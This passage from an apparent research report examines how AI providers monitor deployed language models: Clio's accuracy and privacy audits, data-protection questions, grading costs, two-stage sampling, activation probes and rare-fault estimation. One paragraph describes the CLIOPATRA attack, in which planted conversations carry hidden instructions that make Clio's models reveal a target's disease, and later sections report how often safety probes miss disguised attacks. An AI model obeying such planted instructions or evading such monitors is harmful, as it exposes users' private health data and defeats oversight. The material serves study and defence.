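Three of the five steps rely on a language model to recognise private information and leave it out. Differential privacy, by contrast, is a formal guarantee that sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the results. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions, so they use several imperfect protections and test whether private details get through.

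### Tests of Clio's accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic from a list of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, which covered 18 topics. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the test itself, because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic harmful examples and some of the topics overlapped.

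People also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some of the subjects. In a separate check of the clusters, about 3% of the conversations in each did not clearly belong there.

These errors are small for a survey of what people use Claude for, but far too large for measuring a rare fault. If a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, an error of 3% amounts to 3,000 conversations, or 150 times as many.

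The privacy evidence is mixed. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in Clio's final clusters, but the audit may have been a fairly weak test. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, there were only about 50 of them, and a system that leaked private details in 5% of clusters would still have passed about once in 13 tries.

In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters from its outside research programme, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

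In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attack their own copy of Clio and report a much more worrying result. Their attacker wants to know what disease a particular person has discussed with Claude, and already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants conversations that mention those details so that Clio will group them with the target's conversation. The planted text also contains hidden instructions for Clio's models to copy the text unchanged and reveal the target's disease in the summary. If a cluster needs 50 conversations to be published, the attacker plants 49, so Clio publishes the cluster only if the target's conversation joins it.

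The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the invented target conversations, and its answers were almost always correct. Annamalai and colleagues also found that language-model checks, like Clio's last step, missed major leaks.

The Imperial College audit does not rule out this attack, because it tested only what someone could learn from the published clusters. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. It samples conversations at random and reveals the sampling window only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors reportedly already send Claude very large numbers of conversations.

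Random sampling is a good defence when a study uses only a small share of the traffic. If Clio samples one conversation in 400, the attacker would have to send nearly 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. The defence is much weaker when a study covers most of the conversations in a small group, such as the early users of a new feature.

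### Faults that aggregation hides

After the audit, Anthropic decided to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. This will protect users better, but it will also hide more faults. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a fault that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 would appear about 88 times. A minimum cluster size of 50 would leave it visible, but a minimum of 500 would hide any fault rarer than 200 per 100,000. A minimum size can also hide a problem that is common in only a small part of traffic, such as conversations in a language that few users speak.

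Even a common fault can go unnoticed if Clio groups conversations by something other than the fault. If it groups them by what users asked for, cases of calculator hacking would fall into separate clusters about rent, recipes and homework. An analyst could add a facet for whether the assistant pretended to search the web, but would first have to suspect that it might.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

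Clio can help a provider find cases that its other classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high scores but few flags suggested missed cases, and the classifiers were poor at recognising translations of sexually explicit text.

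The privacy protections also depend on why Anthropic is using Clio. Anthropic's statement to users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations describes its use for studying broad patterns. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

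Anthropic justifies this access by the need to enforce its rules for users. The access is harder to justify when the fault is in the model, because the users whose conversations staff would trace have done nothing wrong.

### Reusing conversations for monitoring

Offline replay also uses personal data, even though users never see the new answers. The candidate model processes a real person's messages, and a grader processes them again along with the new response. If the candidate can search the web during replay, it may also send details from the conversation to another company. OpenAI reports only aggregate findings, which limits what outsiders can learn but does not change how much personal data its own systems process.

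This reuse raises several data-protection questions:

- Does permission to improve models cover the search for faults? OpenAI relies on that permission, but some users who gave it may have been thinking only of training.
- What about people who never used the service? Users can agree to share their own messages, but those messages may describe a patient, an employee or a former partner.
- What happens when someone withdraws permission? If the provider removes that person's conversations from a fixed test set, later results will cover slightly different prompts. If it keeps them, opting out has no effect on data it has already collected.
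- Who else may see the conversations? Rao and colleagues cite research finding that companies can't legally share personal data in activity logs without consent, and that their promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

Companies have good reasons to collect less data from users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and stored copies of those conversations can leak. A company may later find new uses for the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Collecting more could also make monitoring worse if people who feel watched opt out or stop discussing sensitive subjects.

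Safety is a reason to monitor many of the conversations that privacy rules protect, because bad advice about an illness or a crisis can do serious harm. If people with suicidal thoughts prefer temporary chats, a monitor that excludes those chats could miss the most dangerous answers.

A small sample of hidden traffic would improve the estimate more than a very large addition to the visible sample. In the earlier example, no number of extra visible responses would move the estimate from 20 towards the true rate of 32. Grading 100,000 hidden responses with an accurate grader would find about 60 faults. Combining these responses with the 700,000 visible ones would give an estimate of 32, with a margin of error of about 5.

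A provider might be able to get such a sample without storing more conversations. It could grade a random selection of responses as the model produces them and keep only the labels, if users and contracts allow it. A business customer could also run the grader on its own systems and send the provider weekly totals.

With either method, nobody at the provider could read the flagged responses to check them. The grader from the earlier examples would raise about 100 false flags per 100,000 responses, more than the 60 real faults. Its error rate might also differ between hidden and visible traffic. The provider could ask the affected users for permission to read only the flagged responses, but users who agree may have different kinds of conversations from those who refuse.

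## What monitoring costs and how sampling lowers it

Grading costs money even when the provider is free to read the traffic. For offline replay, the main cost of a run is

N × (generation + grading),

where N is the number of responses and the terms in brackets are costs per response. For live capture it is only

N × grading,

because the service has already generated the answer for the user. Both formulas leave out tool environments, storage and staff time.

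### What a run costs

Suppose a provider runs 20 graders on the 150,000 responses from the alert examples, each grader reads 3,000 tokens per response, and the price is $1 per million tokens. Each run uses 9 billion tokens and costs $9,000. Weekly runs would cost about $470,000 a year, and daily runs about $3.3 million.

A single price per token does not show how much of the cost comes from the grader's reasoning. OpenAI launched GPT-5, which Williams and colleagues used as a grader, in August 2025 at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. If each grader writes 1,000 tokens before giving its label, a run costs $11,250 for reading and $30,000 for writing, or about $15 million a year if run daily. This estimate is rough, because prices change and a company that grades with its own model pays for computing time rather than the list price. Reasoning accounts for nearly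 three-quarters of the total, so it is worth testing whether a lower effort setting gives the same labels.

Using one grader for all 20 categories saves much more. At $1 per million tokens, the cost per run falls from $9,000 to $450, or to $750 if the combined instructions add 2,000 tokens. However, a grader checking 20 definitions may miss faults that a specialised grader would catch, especially when a response contains two of them. Rewording the definition of harassment could also change how the grader labels self-harm, so the provider would have to regrade old samples for every category after any edit. A less risky way to save money is to keep the 20 graders separate and put the conversation before the grader's instructions in each prompt, so that the server can process the conversation once and reuse that work for every grader.

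If generating each response also takes 3,000 tokens, it adds only $450 to the $9,000 cost of replaying chats. Coding agent sessions cost far more to replay because the candidate model has to process the result of every tool call. Suppose the replayed end of a session has 100 tool calls, and the candidate and the tool simulator each process 20,000 tokens per call. That makes 4 million tokens, which cost $4 per session at the same price, or $480,000 for 120,000 sessions. Reusing stored work would reduce this considerably, but the provider would also have to maintain copies of the code and read-only versions of network services.

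The example's 450 million tokens of conversation take up only about 2 gigabytes as text. A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, take up far more space. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a 2026 paper on monitoring agents, the activations from a single layer of a small model took up 4 to 41 mebibytes per captured sequence. At that size, the activations for 150,000 responses would take up roughly 0.6 to 6 tebibytes.

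Human review can easily cost more than the graders. The imperfect grader from the earlier examples flags 118 responses per 100,000, which would be 177 flags per category in each run. At five minutes per flag, reading all the flags in 20 categories would take 295 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost almost $15,000.

False alarms also take up staff time. The earlier example of daily tests in 20 categories produced about 73 false alarms a year. If each occupies three people for half a day, they take up about 110 working days of staff time a year. An alarm can also interrupt other work. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when a monitor flags activity in tool-using training runs or evaluations of its most capable models. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

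That system uses a lot of compute because it monitors all of the activity it covers. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. OpenAI also monitors all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment, at what its safety overview calls "significant compute cost". A provider that wants to stop individual harmful actions may need this full coverage. To estimate a rate, it could run a monitor with the same 20% overhead on 150,000 of 100 million daily responses, which would use about 0.03% of the compute needed to serve all 100 million.

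### Two-stage sampling

A random sample is inefficient for a rare fault because almost every response the provider pays to grade is harmless. Two-stage sampling uses a cheap filter to flag responses that are more likely to contain the fault. The provider then grades random samples of both flagged and unflagged responses, and weights the results by each group's share of traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for future replays.

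Suppose a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 responses, and the filter flags 1% of traffic containing 80% of the faults. The rate is then 1,600 per 100,000 among flagged responses and about 4 per 100,000 among the rest. The overall estimate is

R = 0.01 × 1,600 + 0.99 × 4.04 = 20.

The most efficient sample gives each group a number of responses proportional to

W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the group's share of traffic and r is its fault rate as a proportion. Here, about one-sixth of the graded responses should come from the flagged group. A sample of 42,700, made up of 7,100 flagged and 35,600 unflagged responses, gives the same standard error as 150,000 random ones. This is a saving of about 3.5 times and reduces the cost of a run with 20 graders from $9,000 to about $2,600, before the cost of the filters.

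The saving depends mainly on how many faults the filter misses. If the flagged 1% contained 95% of the faults, the provider would need almost ten times fewer graded responses than with random sampling. If it contained only half of them, the provider would need 1.7 times fewer.

For the method to save money, screening a response must also cost less than about 15% as much as grading it. The filter has to screen about 710,000 responses to find 7,100 flagged ones, and this saves the provider about 107,000 gradings. If the provider already runs a suitable classifier on all its traffic for moderation, the flags cost nothing extra.

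The smaller sample makes the estimate depend heavily on a few cases. The 35,600 unflagged responses would contain only one or two faults on average, and each one found adds 2.8 per 100,000 to the estimate. Finding none would give a rate of about 16 per 100,000, and finding three would give about 24. The usual standard-error interval is unreliable with so few cases. With a specificity of 99.9%, the grader would also wrongly mark about 36 of these responses as faulty, so somebody should read all the responses it marks before the provider calculates the rate.

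If the provider skips the unflagged group because grading it finds so few faults, it will measure 16 faults per 100,000 responses instead of 20, and the size of that error could change without warning. Suppose a new model doubles the true rate to 40, but its faulty answers are worded differently and the filter catches only 40% of them. The flagged group would still contain 16 faults per 100,000 responses, so the chart would stay flat. A sample of 35,600 unflagged responses would reveal the problem, because it would contain about nine faults instead of one or two.

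### Small classifiers and probes as filters

AI companies already use filters that need little computing to choose which conversations to inspect more closely, though usually to block misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computing needed to screen Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, this cut the computing to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier used.

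The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, but it accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it had to check everything. It would also be too expensive for the two-stage sample above. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations Claude already computed while answering. The final system cost over 40 times less than the single large classifier and flagged 0.05% of production traffic. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip design paper that summarises current practice, Anthropic estimates the overhead at roughly 1% of compute, compared with 23.7% for its first published system.

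Other measurements suggest that probes add little overhead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that capturing activations slowed the model by 0.067% when it processed eight requests at once, though this figure excludes the time to run the probe itself. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a model with a probe attached used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of memory, while adding a separate safety model raised the total to between 8.0 and 22.8 gigabytes.

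*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful evidence on accuracy. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models that Google DeepMind had prompted to do the same. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed |
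|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Older attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The chosen probe does somewhat better on short attacks than the hypothetical filter above, which flags 1% of traffic and misses 20% of faults, but it does much worse on disguised attacks. If a filter flagged 1% of traffic and missed 42.5% of faults, two-stage sampling would cut monitoring costs by a factor of only about 1.9.

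A filter can fail badly on traffic unlike its training data. The older probes, trained on short prompts, missed nearly all the attacks hidden in very long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts fixed this but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues got similar results more cheaply by changing the probe's design. Their chosen probe, for instance, scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, so a long harmless passage can't dilute a harmful one.

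They also tried sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The 2025 paper *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* had already proposed using probes as a first filter in this way. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes on a 27-billion-parameter model outperformed three separate language models, including GPT-4o mini, but all three were small or fairly old by 2026 standards.

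Most of this evidence comes from detecting dangerous requests, such as requests for malware, and probes may not detect a model's own faults, such as fabricated facts, as easily. Building a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a business customer using a closed model doesn't have. Each new model has different activations, so the provider has to retrain the probe for every release and measure again how many faults it misses.

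A filter can also flag more traffic than its threshold was meant to allow. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, researchers used 100 harmless examples to set a threshold that should have wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless cases, but it flagged 18.7% of new ones. In two-stage sampling, this mainly raises the cost, because the provider can count how much traffic the filter flags and adjust the weights. In a system that blocks responses, it would mean wrongly blocking nearly twice as many users as planned.

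### Estimating very rare faults

Even a tenfold saving doesn't help much with a fault that occurs once in 10 million responses. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring very high reliability takes a prohibitive number of responses. To show with 95% confidence that a model is 99.999% reliable, a tester would need about 300,000 consecutive responses without a failure.

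Cheaper methods exist, and which one suits depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. A one-in-10-million fault might have a tiny chance of occurring on every prompt, in which case a tester can learn a lot by studying a few prompts closely. Or it might be almost certain to occur on one strange prompt in 10 million, in which case studying other prompts will not reveal it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces the fault, take the ten highest values and extrapolate from them. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, they assume that for large n

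−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k).

The constants C and k come from fitting a line to the ten values on suitable scales. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the fault once in 10^6 tries, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10^4 tries. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the fault about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

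Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they tended to err on the safe side.

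Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten highest values follow the pattern of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts in what users ask. A language model wrote their prompts specifically to elicit the dangerous information, so their forecasts don't estimate how often ordinary users would see it. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could track the highest probability during a deployment and forecast how much longer the risk will stay low. That would suit drift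 monitoring well, but going from 1,000 prompts to 100 million daily responses means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, and they tested at most three.

Measuring a small probability for each prompt is itself expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

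(1/k) Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and unsafe models, and h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in five. In the simplest case, each harmful answer then counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 harmful answers in 500 tries give an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce none.

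On five small open-weight models, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The same experiments show why one answer per prompt is a poor safety test. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they tried each request 10,000 times.

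Small changes in wording also had large effects. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for a paraphrase it was 19%. A provider therefore can't estimate its traffic's risk from a few prompts, however precisely it measures each one. Angell and colleagues combined their method with an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues. Using 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests, they reliably predicted the worst risks among the other 70%.

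Estimates below about one in 10,000 are harder to trust, because the comparison used only 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. The method also needs the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't write out their reasoning first. Importance sampling is particularly difficult for long answers, because the correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens. A 1% difference in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens changes an answer's weight by a factor of about 21,000.

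Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the unsafe version directly and penalise changes that make the weights unstable. Unlike the activation method, theirs doesn't need examples of the rare event to start. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. But those events were the appearance of particular tokens, which the researchers chose because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. Even on the much smaller GPT-2, one estimate in 20 for the rarest events was typically wrong by a factor of about 16 or more.
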